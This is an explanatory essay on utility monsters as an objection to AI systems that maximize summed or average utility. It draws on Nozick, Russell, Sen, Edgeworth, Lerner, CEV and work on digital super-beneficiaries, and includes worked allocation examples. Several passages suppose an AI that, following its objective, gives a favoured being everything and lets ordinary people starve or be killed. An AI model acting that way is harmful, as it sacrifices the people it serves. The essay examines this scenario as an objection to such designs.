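# Utility monsters and unbounded welfare capacity as objections to an AI that maximizes summed utility

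## Summed utility as an AI's goal and Nozick's objection to it

A utility monster is an imagined being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in 1974, in a few pages of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that also circulate separately as *Constraints and Animals*. He used it to object to utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness or well-being. The objection also applies to artificial intelligence because some researchers have taken that total, or something close to it, as a machine's goal. If one party could gain more than everyone else would lose, a machine with this goal would serve that party at everyone else's expense.

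### What the machine would add up

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that are better for someone or that they prefer. Write $u_i(o)$ for the number that person $i$'s function gives to outcome $o$. Summed utility is the total over all individuals. Since a machine rarely knows for certain where an action will lead, it weights each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action $a$ with the highest expected sum:

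$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,\sum_i u_i(o)$$

Suppose one action gives three people 2 units each for certain, while a gamble gives one of them a 50% chance of 20 units and the other two nothing. The expected total is 6 for the safe action and 10 for the gamble, so the machine chooses the gamble. The formula has no term for who receives the units or how evenly they are distributed.

The usual argument for summing utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) explains in *Human Compatible*, if everyone in a population is indifferent between two outcomes, an agent acting for them should be indifferent too. Given this premise and some fairly weak conditions on rational choice, the agent must maximize a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem does not identify the weights, as *Putting Context into Preference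 Aggregation* (2026) points out, and Harsanyi had to argue separately that an impartial agent should make them equal. The theorem also assumes that everyone holds the same factual beliefs. Where they don't, Russell notes, each person's weight has to change over time in proportion to how well their beliefs fit what happens.

### Two meanings of utility, and a missing unit

The numbers in the formula can stand for welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it, or for a numerical summary of what someone prefers. Economists and AI researchers mostly use the second sense, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundation in the 1940s. As Russell (2022) explains in *If We Succeed*, they showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, we can view the agent as having a utility function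 and maximizing its expected value.

That result doesn't involve happiness. Someone may strongly want a forest they will never visit to survive. Their preference function then gives the forest's survival a high number, though it may not improve their life. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn for this sort of reason that the sum of people's reported preferences may not track their total welfare.

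A von Neumann–Morgenstern function also has no fixed size. Suppose a machine can arrange a film, a walk or an evening at home for Alice and Bob together. Alice likes the film best and home least, and she finds the walk exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. The numbers 10, 5 and 0 capture this, since half of 10 is 5. So do 20, 10 and 0. Bob likes home best and the film least, and for him the walk is exactly as good as a three-in-four chance of staying home, with the film otherwise. Home at 8, the walk at 6 and the film at 0 fit Bob, and so do 24, 18 and 0. Multiplying a function by a positive constant multiplies every expected value by that constant and leaves their order alone, so Alice's two lists predict the same choices, and so do Bob's. The sum is another matter:

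| Numbers used | Film | Walk | Home | Machine picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice 10, 5, 0 and Bob 0, 6, 8 | 10 | 11 | 8 | Walk |
| Alice's numbers doubled | 20 | 16 | 8 | Film |
| Bob's numbers tripled | 10 | 23 | 24 | Home |

Alice's preferences are the same in all three rows, and so are Bob's. The machine therefore cannot determine from their choices which row is right, so somebody has to supply a common unit, and here the choice of unit determines how they spend the evening. Adding a constant to one person's numbers does not change which option wins, because it raises every total equally. But multiplying Alice's numbers by a million would make her a utility monster on paper, even though Alice herself had not changed.

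Russell makes the same point with lollipops and pinpricks. Alice may value them at +1 and −1, or at +1000 and −1000, and either way she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. The economist William Stanley Jevons had argued in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, and that nobody could find out if the difference applied equally to all its feelings. Russell is less pessimistic, because if Alice and Bob smile alike over a lollipop and their brains respond alike, it seems odd to insist that their enjoyment differs by a factor of a thousand. His argument is reasonable for two humans, but it relies on their having similar bodies, so it helps much less with a mind built differently.

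Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, start from the case where an extra amount $t$ of some good raises each person's utility by exactly $t$, whatever else that person has. The good can then serve as a common unit of utility. They show that the unit need not be a physical good. But several units can fit the same preferences, and the resulting sums will generally rank the options differently, so choosing a unit takes further economic or moral considerations. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that any of these units measures felt happiness.

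An AI that learns people's utilities from their behaviour can have a common unit of utility built into it without anyone discussing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common model of human choice in machine learning, in which the probability that a person picks option $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Only the product of $\beta$ and $U$ affects the prediction, so the model predicts the same choices for a person with large utilities and a low $\beta$ as for one with small utilities and a high $\beta$. A designer who assumes the same $\beta$ for everybody therefore chooses a common unit, and people whose choices are steadier get larger utilities in the sum.

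### Who has proposed such a machine

In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks how a machine should evaluate consequences that affect many people. He considers it plausible that the machine should weigh everyone's preferences equally and "maximize the sum of everyone's utilities". He returned to the idea in an exchange with Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, who reports it in *Human-Compatible AI*. Gardels had worried that aligning AI with "human values" would impose one set of values on everybody. Russell replied that "a simple utilitarian AI", one that maximizes the sum for all humanity, would not do this, because it would learn a separate model of each person's preferences. An action that affected only Chinese people would reflect their preferences, and one that affected only Americans would reflect theirs. Conflicts between preferences would require trade-offs no matter who made the decision.

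Russell then added that a person's right to life trumps someone else's religious belief that requires killing them, which "puts an upper bound on the weight" such a belief can have. A plain sum has no such bound, so with enough believers, or enough fervour, it would favour killing the victim. The remark therefore already modifies simple summing, and in roughly the place the utility monster objection targets. Russell knows the objection. The 2019 slides *Provably Beneficial AI* list utility monsters under the heading "One robot, many humans", and in *If We Succeed* Russell still counts how to combine many people's interests among the open research problems.

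Work on present-day language models also uses summed or average utility, which rank every option identically when the set of users is fixed. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends utilitarian aggregation as the target for fine-tuning, the stage of training that adjusts a model to its users' preferences. The model maximizes users' expected utility, subject to a penalty for moving far from its starting version. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) asks whether training methods push a model toward higher average utility at all. One difficulty is that a vote looks the same whether the voter cares a great deal or is choosing between options they like equally.

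*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a transformative AI that manages the whole economy to maximize a "Benthamite" sum of utilities, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. This sum grows with each person's utility and with the number of people. The model rules out utility monsters by assuming that everyone gets the same utility from the same consumption.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would drop the aim of serving humanity's aggregate preferences. Instead, each AI system would follow norms suited to its social role, and the people concerned would negotiate these norms.

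### The monster in its original setting

Nozick's passage comes in a discussion of how people may treat animals. The larger subject is side constraints, which are limits on what one may do to a person however great the benefit to others. Animals are a useful test because most people don't extend such limits to them. Nozick considers the position "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we should maximize the total happiness of all living beings and may sacrifice an animal whenever the benefits exceed its loss, but we may never sacrifice a human for the benefit of others. Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, stresses that this is not Nozick's own view. Nozick introduces the position as "too minimal" and rejects it almost at once.

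Nozick introduces the utility monster while arguing against the position "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people." A utility monster gets "enormously greater gains in utility" from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Nozick objects that utilitarianism seems to require, unacceptably, that everyone be "sacrificed in the monster's maw" to increase total utility. He then supposes that people are "utility devourers" with respect to animals, always gaining more from an animal's death than the animal loses. In that case, the position would have us sacrifice animals almost always, which Nozick thinks makes them too subordinate to people.

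Humans therefore play the utility monster's role in the passage that introduces it. Russell makes a similar comparison in response to the claim that utility monsters are merely theoretical. He argues that, in a sense, all humans are utility monsters relative to rats and bacteria, and that public policy pays little attention to what rats prefer. The comparison makes it harder to dismiss the case as too strange to think about. It may also make the monster's claim seem less absurd, since many people are comfortable with putting human interests first.

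Replacing the total with an average does not solve the problem. Nozick points out that maximizing average utility would let one person kill everyone else if doing so made the killer ecstatic, and so happier than the old average. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly concludes that an AI that maximizes average utility would aim for a small population, which it could pursue by means ranging from birth control to killing.

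### The objection as an argument

Applied to an AI, the objection has three premises:

1. The AI does whatever raises the sum of utility the most.
2. There could be a being that gains more from the sacrifice of everyone else than all of them together lose.
3. Sacrificing everyone else to that being would be wrong.

The AI would therefore do something wrong in some circumstances because it was working as designed. The second premise assumes that gains and losses have a common unit. Jevons would have rejected that assumption. Nozick grants it, and his objection is meant to hold even if interpersonal comparison, the judgment that one person's gain is larger than another's, poses no problem.

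Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up a premise. Those who doubt that welfare can vary so much between beings deny premise 2. So do those who hold that each individual's utility has an upper limit, or that the correct way to compare people puts everyone on the same range, at least if the rest of the population is large. Others deny premise 1 by designing a different machine, such as one that gives less weight to gains for someone already well off, or one that respects constraints even when a sacrifice would increase total utility. An upper limit or a common range also counts as denying premise 1 if it is a design choice with no theory of welfare behind it. Others deny premise 3 and accept that the monster should have what it asks for.

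A good deal hangs on "could" in premise 2. A moral theory that claims to cover every case has to answer for every conceivable being. A machine has to deal only with those it will meet, so an engineer might reasonably ignore a creature that can never exist. There are three routes by which a real party might come to dominate the sum:

- **Capacity:** a being might be able to have far more welfare than anyone else, or to draw far more of it from the same resources.
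- **Intensity:** a being might want things so strongly, or so entirely without limit, that its preferences outweigh everybody else's.
- **Copies:** a being with ordinary welfare and ordinary wants, such as a mind that runs as software, might exist in so many copies that together they outweigh the rest.

### A machine that means it

Human utilitarians seldom have the power to sacrifice everyone to a utility monster, and most would balk if they had it. A machine with a fixed goal would not hold back unless its designers built it to. Russell raises this objection in general form against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimizes it. A catastrophe then requires only a very competent machine and an objective that omits something people care about, even if the machine has no malice or consciousness. Russell compares this to stories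 in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two.

Russell proposes a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want, learns from their behaviour and lets them switch it off. This addresses the machine's ignorance of each person's utility function, but does much less to address the problem of summing utilities. Even if the machine had learned everyone's preferences perfectly, including the monster's, favouring the monster would still produce the largest total. The victims' objections would not change this, because the total would already include their losses.

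An early discussion of such a machine appeared on LessWrong, a forum for essays on AI risk and rationality. *Value Stability and Aggregation* (jimrandomh, 2011) describes "HapMax", a rule that scores each person's happiness minus pain at every moment and adds up the scores. In its example, a hundred-foot monster appears in Tokyo and explains that eating people makes it very happy, because the volume of its brain's reward center grows with the cube of its height. (At about seventeen times human height, the monster would have a reward center with roughly five thousand times the volume of a human's.) A true follower of HapMax would stand in front of the tanks to give the monster more time. jimrandomh distinguishes such a follower from a human who merely professes the rule.

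The replies addressed different premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, answered that HapMax was not malfunctioning when it fed the monster, and that the result was bad by human preferences but perfectly good by HapMax's. The commenter PhilGoetz asked what was wrong with feeding the monster, and whether two people in a space capsule with enough oxygen for one should both die. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because both people in the capsule will die if neither gives way, while the monster's victims would have gone on living if it had not been fed.

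The main worry in jimrandomh's post was different from both, and in some ways more practical. Even if no utility monster exists, a bug or a cosmic ray striking the hardware could cause the machine to treat an ordinary person as one. A single faulty utility function could then dominate the sum by rescaling itself, as in the million-fold Alice example, but by accident.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

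Yudkowsky had by then proposed a goal for AI that also draws on what everybody wants but combines it differently. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a first powerful AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer to the people we would like to be. "Extrapolated" means that mistakes are corrected. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B. The AI would work out such corrected wishes for all of humanity, including how people would influence one another along the way.

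CEV differs from a plain sum because it requires coherence. The AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree and no strong disagreement counters them. In a plain sum, one person's gain cancels an equal loss to someone else, and any surplus, however small, is enough to act on. Yudkowsky wants it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it, so that the AI is slow to act and sensitive to objections. Steering humanity toward one narrow future takes more consensus than ruling one out. If people's wishes prove too confused or unpredictable to extrapolate, the young AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way. These safeguards would make it harder for a utility monster to get everyone else sacrificed over their objections, though CEV does give stronger wishes more weight.

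## Why a sum gives resources to whoever gains most from them

A utility monster can ruin everyone else without anyone having to be killed. If a machine that maximizes summed utility controls the food, energy or money people live on, it can ruin them just by dividing those resources to make total utility as large as possible. How much it leaves for ordinary people depends on how fast each party's utility rises as its share grows.

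### The allocation rule

Take a fixed stock of some resource, and suppose that each person's utility depends only on their own share. Economists call the utility that one more unit would add a person's marginal utility. If the last unit in Alice's share adds 3 to her utility and would add 5 to Bob's, moving it to Bob raises the total by 2, so the machine moves it. It continues until no further move helps. Write $x_i$ for person $i$'s share and $R$ for the whole stock. The machine maximizes $\sum_i u_i(x_i)$ subject to $\sum_i x_i = R$, and at the maximum there is a single number $\lambda$ such that

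$$u_i'(x_i) = \lambda \ \text{ if } x_i > 0, \qquad u_i'(0) \le \lambda \ \text{ if } x_i = 0.$$

To maximize the sum, resources must be divided so that the last unit adds the same utility for everyone who receives any, and so that anyone who receives none would gain no more than that from a first unit. This rule includes no term for how well off anyone already is.

For most people and most goods, each further unit adds less utility than the one before. A second coat, for example, helps its owner less than the first. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and it is why utilitarians can usually recommend fairly equal shares. If everyone has the same utility function and its returns diminish, equal marginal utilities mean equal shares. The economist Amartya Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the equality comes from an assumption about people, and equality itself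 adds nothing to the sum. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) also reports the main defence of the rule. Harsanyi and the philosopher Richard Hare both argued that giving everyone's interests equal weight means counting equal gains equally. Sen replies that when people differ, counting their gains equally can conflict with making them equally well off.

Without diminishing returns, even identical people can fare very differently. Suppose two people each get $x^2$ utility from $x$ units of a resource, so that every unit adds more than the last. Splitting 10 units evenly yields 25 + 25 = 50, while giving one of them everything yields 100. An AI that maximizes the sum would therefore give everything to one person, and it would have to choose that person at random because the total is the same either way.

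All of this concerns how resources turn into utility. The AI still gives each unit of utility the same weight, whoever has it. Giving less weight to a better-off person's utility would be a different rule from maximizing the sum.

### One being among a hundred people

Now suppose the AI divides 1,000 units of a resource among 100 ordinary people and one unusual being. If an ordinary person's utility from $x$ units is $u(x)$, the being's is $100\,u(x)$. Equal shares would be about 9.9 units each.

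If utility is simply proportional to resources, every unit adds 100 with the being and 1 with anyone else, and the being takes everything. If utility is the square root of resources, an ordinary person's marginal utility is $1/(2\sqrt{x})$ and the being's, with $m$ units, is $100/(2\sqrt{m})$. These are equal when $m = 10{,}000\,x$. Since $m + 100x = 1{,}000$, each person gets about 0.1 unit and the being about 990. Two functions with faster diminishing returns complete the table:

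| Ordinary person's utility | Curvature $\eta$ | Being's share of the stock | Units for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 1/2 | 99% | 0.1 |
| $\ln x$ | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| $-1/x$ | 2 | 9% | 9.1 |

The curvature $\eta$ measures how quickly returns diminish. In each row marginal utility is proportional to $x^{-\eta}$, so doubling someone's share divides their marginal utility by $2^{\eta}$. A being $a$ times as efficient as the others then gets $a^{1/\eta}$ times an ordinary share, and among $n$ ordinary people its fraction of the stock is

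$$\frac{a^{1/\eta}}{a^{1/\eta} + n}.$$

(At $\eta = 0$ the exponent is undefined, and everything goes to the most efficient party.) The being's share depends on the size of the population but not on the size of the stock. To get half of a stock shared with eight billion people, a being with logarithmic utility would have to be eight billion times as efficient as they are. With square-root utility, it would have to be about 89,000 times as efficient. Judging how dangerous a given advantage in efficiency is therefore requires knowing the curvature as well, and a designer has little idea what that would be for an unfamiliar kind of mind.

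Suppose next that nobody can live on less than 1 unit. In the square-root case, the machine now adds nothing to the total by giving people 0.1 unit each, because they would die anyway. If death scores zero, giving someone a whole unit adds 1 to the total, but taking that unit from a being that holds 1,000 subtracts about 1.6. So the machine gives the being everything and lets all 100 people die, for a total of 3,162. Keeping everyone alive on 1 unit each would have yielded 3,100, about 2% less.

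That result depends on how the machine scores survival. If it scored being alive 1 higher, it would keep all 100 people alive on exactly 1 unit each. In the logarithmic and $-1/x$ cases, everyone lives comfortably above the minimum, provided death scores no higher than life at the minimum.

The assumption that the stock is fixed also matters. Sen notes that if the division affects how much there is to divide, the machine has to include that effect when it compares gains and losses. If the 100 people produced the 1,000 units by their own work, starving them would shrink the stock, so the machine would have to feed them at least enough to keep them working. It would lose that reason to feed them if machines could do the work instead.

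Averaging over all 101 parties would favour the same division, and Walter Barta accordingly counts average utilitarianism among the theories vulnerable to utility monsters in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021). But if the average excludes the dead, killing can raise it, as Nozick pointed out, and the result can be worse than under a sum. In the logarithmic case, feeding everyone yields a total of 782 and an average below 8. If only the being survived and received all 1,000 units, the total and the average would both be 691. A machine that maximized the average among survivors would therefore kill the other 100 people, while one that maximized the sum would feed them.

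### Efficiency, curvature and upper limits

A utility monster's marginal utility can diminish. The square-root being's returns diminish exactly as fast as everyone else's, and it still gets 99% of the resources. People often describe the monster instead as a creature whose marginal utility never diminishes. The LessWrong essay *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* introduces Nozick's example this way, and concludes that there would be no reason to share with such a creature.

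The property is not enough either. A being might gain a constant 0.1 utility from every unit of resources, while each of 100 ordinary people has utility equal to the square root of their units. An ordinary person gains more than 0.1 from the next unit until they have 25. With 1,000 units to share, each person therefore gets 10 and the being gets nothing. With 10,000 units, each person gets 25 and the being gets the remaining 7,500, along with every unit that anyone produces afterwards. Barta sorts utility monsters by the shape of their utility curves, and one of his types is a being like this, which gains slowly but is insatiable. His example is a king who lets the peasants eat, though never until they are full, and gives the rest to a court that never tires of feasting.

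Whether a being's utility has an upper limit doesn't determine how much it receives. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, yet the being with that function receives only half the resources. A being that gains 100 from each of its first 1,000 units and nothing from any more can never have a utility above 100,000, but among people who gain 1 from each unit, it receives the whole stock if there are at most 1,000 units. It only has to gain more from each available unit than anyone else would.

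Barta tries to dismiss most monsters by arguing that nobody can be obliged to supply infinite goods. He then concedes that one could redefine the monster as a being that should get everything available, which is a finite amount. He finds nothing wrong with that result because it only uses all available resources to increase utility, but that use of resources is what Nozick objects to.

### Edgeworth and Sen on unequal capacity

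The idea that a sum favours those who turn resources into happiness most efficiently is much older than the utility monster. The economist Edgeworth was the first to develop it thoroughly, and he welcomed it. In *The Hedonical Calculus*, he looked for the distribution of wealth and work, and the kind and number of people, that would produce the greatest possible happiness. He published the essay in 1879 and again, with slight changes, in his book *Mathematical Psychics* (1881).

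Edgeworth says that one individual has a greater capacity for happiness than another if the same wealth gives them more pleasure and the same increase in wealth gives them a greater increase in pleasure. He saw that one condition could hold without the other, and that the second mainly determines who should get the wealth. To find the best distribution, he first gives everyone just enough to reach the zero point of happiness, then hands out the rest in small increments. The first increment goes to someone of the highest capacity, and the next goes to another person of the same capacity, because the first recipient would now gain less. The next group receives nothing more until the top group's gains from further wealth have fallen to the level of the next group's. As a result, people with equal capacity receive equal amounts, and people with greater capacity receive more.

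Without the guaranteed minimum, some people's welfare might fall below zero. Edgeworth thought it would not fall far, since refined pleasures could hardly make up for severe want. He added that if having nothing meant infinite pain, then in a famine even people with unequal capacities for pleasure would get equal shares. But in the logarithmic case, utility falls without limit as a share approaches zero, and the being still gets 100 times an ordinary person's share however small the stock is, although the difference in the amount of food shrinks.

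Edgeworth also thought differences in capacity gave some utilitarian ground for the privileges of humans over animals, of "civilised above savage", of birth and talent, and of men over women. He wanted people to apply the principle that everyone counts for one "very cautiously" until a science of measuring pleasure existed, and he favoured extra votes for people with more capacity for happiness over equal suffrage. He concluded from the same calculus that people above a certain level of capacity should have as many children as possible and people below it should have none.

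He had measured none of this. He admitted that some applications rested on "supposed, rather than ascertained, differences of capacity", and these matched the social ranks of Victorian England. A machine that learned its estimates of capacity from human opinion could repeat the same error and distribute resources accordingly.

Maximizing a sum also gives less to whoever gains least, as Sen showed in *On Economic Inequality* (1973) and restated in his 1979 lecture. In his example, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as another person, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". A machine maximizing the sum gives the disabled person less income, so they lose both because money does less for them and because they get less of it. With square-root utility and 100 units of income to divide, the pleasure-wizard gets 80 and the disabled person 20. With logarithmic utility, the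 split is 67 to 33.

Sen's example concerns people who are both worse off and helped less by each extra unit of money. Someone who is worse off overall can still gain more from extra money, as a person who needs a wheelchair might, and then maximizing the sum favours them. Sen doesn't claim that need should always win, but giving any independent weight to being worse off is enough to depart from the sum. Rescaling utility so that a disabled person's gains count for more would avoid the result, but the numbers would then reflect a moral judgment instead of how much the money helps. For the argument about AI, the example shows that summing can produce an objectionable division when one party is only twice as efficient as another, a situation most people would find far easier to believe in than a utility monster.

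### Lerner's argument from ignorance

An AI that maximizes summed utility may lack information about who gains most from resources. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), the economist Abba Lerner argued that resources should be divided equally in that case. If one unit then moves from one person to another, it is as likely to go to the person with the greater capacity to benefit as to the person with less, so differences in capacity don't change the expected total. But because of diminishing returns, the loser gives up a unit worth more, on average, than the one the winner gains, so the move lowers the expected total.

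In the square-root example, suppose one of the 101 parties is 100 times as efficient as the others, but the machine has no information about which one. Each has a 1-in-101 chance of being the efficient one, so each has the same expected utility function, about $1.98\sqrt{x}$. The best division is 9.9 units apiece, with an expected total of 629. This argument for equal division depends on diminishing returns. If utility were proportional to resources, every division would have the same expected total, so the machine could give everything to one party without lowering it.

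Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, tightened the argument by replacing ignorance with the statistical assumption that income has no connection with capacity. If we sort people by their unknown capacities, every group then has the same average income, and within each group of identical people an equal division is best. But Friedman thought this success undermined the case. He argued that talk of capacities is empty unless measuring them is at least conceivable. He then asked whether Lerner would accept the result if somebody did measure them and found a hundred Americans so efficient as "pleasure machines" that the maximum required each to have ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. He took the analysis to suggest that equality is a more basic aim than maximum satisfaction. This objection came largely from the economist Henry Simons, who had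 published it in 1938.

If an AI can measure capacity, Friedman's supposition becomes a practical question. An AI that maximizes the sum also has a strong reason to measure it. In the square-root example, finding the efficient being lets the AI raise the total from 629 to 3,178, about five times as much.

The protection also weakens long before the machine is certain. *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007) says Lerner's most controversial assumption is that every way of matching utility functions to people is equally likely. That assumption no longer holds once there is any evidence about a particular individual. Suppose the machine thinks one candidate has a 10% chance of being the efficient being and spreads the other 90% evenly over the rest. The candidate already gets a quarter of the stock. If the chance is 50%, the candidate gets 92% of the stock and everyone else is left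 with 0.8 units, below the survival minimum, even though the machine has the wrong candidate half the time.

### Long lives and collective monsters

The examples so far have a single efficient being, but the economist Gregory Ponthiere extends the idea to groups in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?* (2024). He begins by answering the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had argued that Nozick's monster is hardly conceivable because its life would have to be millions of times as good as anyone else's. Ponthiere replies that only sensitivity to resources matters. If we subtract 4,000 from the square-root being's utility at every level, it still takes 99% of the stock, even though it ends up at about −850, far worse off than anyone else.

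Ponthiere then defines a monster using a number $S$. Someone is an $S$-utility monster if maximizing the sum leaves each ordinary person at most a fraction $S$ of an equal share. The square-root being leaves each ordinary person 1% of an equal share, the logarithmic one about 50%, and the $-1/x$ one about 92%. Which of them counts as a monster depends on a moral judgment about how small a share is too small. A group is a collective monster if its members together leave each other person at most a fraction $S$ of an equal share, even though no member would do so alone.

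His candidates are people who live longer. Suppose they live $K$ times as long as others and have the same utility function in each period of life. They spread a given stock over more time, so an extra unit reaches them when they are poorer per year and does more good. The sum is largest when everyone has the same amount per year of life, which gives the long-lived $K$ times as much in total. With $N$ ordinary people and $O$ long-lived ones, the long-lived are an $S$-collective monster when

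$$K \ge \frac{1}{S} + \left(\frac{1}{S} - 1\right)\frac{N}{O}.$$

This holds for any utility function with diminishing returns, because the curvature cancels out. In Ponthiere's Australian example, the longer-lived half of the population lives about 40% longer than the other half, so the shorter-lived half gets 83% of an equal share. Few would call that predation, and Ponthiere suggests that we should probably reserve the term for much smaller values of $S$. The longer-lived half would have to live 19 times as long to leave the others with only a tenth of an equal share. No human group outlives another by that much, but a commenter on the LessWrong essay had already suggested that a very long lifespan or superintelligence could make a being extremely good at turning resources into satisfied preferences.

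The sum's treatment of the long-lived seems reasonable if each year of life deserves equal provision, but unfair if each person does, especially since those who die young have already lost out. Ponthiere adds that Nozick's complaint does not depend on how much is left over. Nozick objects to taking from one person because another would gain more, and on that view the Australian transfer is wrong even with 83% left over.

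## Whether a being with a vastly greater capacity for welfare could exist

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) doubts that anyone can imagine a being that gains as much from resources as Nozick's objection requires. He pictures several billion people on starvation rations while the monster has everything else. A small fraction of the monster's resources would relieve all that misery, so for this distribution to produce the highest total, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as good as that of anyone we know. Parfit suggests thinking of the luckiest person you know and asking what a life a million times as much worth living would be like. He compares the gap to the one between our lives and those of barely conscious creatures, such as Plato's "contented oysters", and concludes that we cannot imagine the monster's life "even in the dimmest way".

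Parfit took this to weaken the example, though he thought that even an impossible case could partially test a moral principle. He also offered utilitarians the reply that the monster would be like a god, and that in its presence we might waver in our belief that we have a right to equality with it, much as we deny that lower animals have a right to equality with us. Two years later, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) concluded more firmly that the monster is not a good objection, because we cannot test a principle on a case we cannot imagine.

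If Parfit is right, we should distrust our feeling that it would be wrong to sacrifice everyone to the monster, because we can't imagine its life well enough to compare it with ours. This limit matters less for an AI, which needs only an estimate of the monster's utility and gives the monster the resources if the estimate is high enough. The danger disappears only if the monster cannot exist. Parfit calls it a "deep impossibility" because it would take a major change in the laws of nature, including the laws of human nature, but a mind that runs as software need not follow the laws of human nature.

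Parfit's factor of millions also comes from setting one being against all of humanity. A thousandfold advantage is enough to worry about if the beings that have it are at all common. With square-root utility, a single being would have to get about 890,000 times as much utility as a person from any given share to take 99% of a stock shared with eight billion people. But a being that gets 1,000 times as much would receive a million times a person's share, so 8,000 such beings would take half the stock. With logarithmic utility, taking half would require eight million of them.

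### Cheaper and faster minds

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, make the most detailed case that beings with a vastly greater capacity for welfare than humans could exist. They consider "utility monster" pejorative and instead use "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They describe seven ways digital minds could get more welfare from each unit of resource, not counting rapid copying, which adds more minds, or stronger preferences, which are hard to compare between minds.

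The simplest way digital minds could get more welfare from the same resources is by having a lower cost of living. A digital mind needs no food or housing, and Shulman and Bostrom expect its hardware to become much cheaper to run than a human body is to support. In their example, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Almost any theory of welfare would count this as more efficient, provided digital minds have welfare at all. A forum post from Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence for the cost comparison beyond alluding to falling hardware prices.

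Cheap living also does not, by itself, earn a mind a larger share. Suppose a digital mind gets as much from 1 unit as a person gets from 120, so that its utility is $u(120x)$. If $\eta$ is again the curvature, the mind's share relative to an ordinary person's is

$$120^{(1-\eta)/\eta}.$$

Suppose a digital mind needs only 1/120 of the energy a person does. An AI that maximizes summed utility would give it 120 times a person's share of energy if utility is square-root, the same share if utility is logarithmic, and only about 9% of that share if utility is $-1/x$, because so little is enough to satisfy it. The digital mind's low energy needs matter more when the AI has to decide whom to keep alive. If there isn't enough energy for everyone, letting one person die frees enough to run 120 digital minds.

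Digital minds might also think faster than humans. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human brains. A mind run 1,000 times faster would live 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. At a million times human speed, an 80-year life would pass in about 42 minutes. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin also suggest that a digital mind could pack many lifetimes into hours. This speed adds welfare only if welfare depends on subjective time rather than clock time. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that it does, and that running the same computation in half the time produces the same amount of experience.

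However, doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware, at least up to speeds well beyond ours, so the 1,000 subjective years cost about as much as running 1,000 minds at ordinary speed for a year. Speed does little to lower the price of a subjective year, but it lets one individual keep buying more of them. An ordinary person whose income rises a thousandfold still experiences only one year per calendar year, whereas the fast mind's returns on extra money hardly diminish. This makes it as insatiable as the court in Barta's example. Shulman and Bostrom add that extra speed benefits a mind that already exists, so it counts even for people who think we have reason to help existing individuals but not to create happy new ones.

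Living 1,000 times as long may not make a life 1,000 times as good. *Negative Utility Monsters* argues that having enough years to complete one's core projects makes a huge difference, but that any further years are only "a minor bonus". On this view, more good life cannot give the monster massive gains. The paper avoids this problem by starting the monster in misery. It follows Parfit in holding that we cannot plausibly cap the badness of suffering as it accumulates, so a monster that lives long enough can begin as far below zero as we like. Relieving its suffering would then be an enormous gain. The monster needs only ordinary pain that lasts an extraordinarily long time, not unimaginable bliss, and a fast digital mind could go through a thousand years of such pain in one year.

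### More pleasure and stronger pleasure

Some of Shulman and Bostrom's suggestions concern how a life feels. They matter most under hedonism, the theory that welfare consists entirely of pleasure and the absence of pain, and to some extent under any theory that counts pleasure as one good among others.

A designer could change how much of a life is pleasant, which Shulman and Bostrom call its hedonic skew. Hunger limits how much we enjoy food, libido limits how much we enjoy sex, and boredom dulls most repeated pleasures. These feelings evolved because they led to reproduction, whether or not they made anyone happy. A digital mind could do without these limits and much of the suffering, and spend nearly all its time in pleasant states that people reach only occasionally. Humans could also alter themselves, but that might take brain surgery or careful use of drugs, and someone who changed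 radically might not remain the same person.

*Questions about and Objections* points out that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever. A hedonist could still call such a mind a super-beneficiary. But if a good life needs a balance of different goods, the mind might do worse than a human, since boredom helps move us on to something else. Hedonic skew, in which a mind spends more of its time in pleasant states, also stays within the human range of feeling, so it cannot improve a life by more than the ratio of the best human states to the average one.

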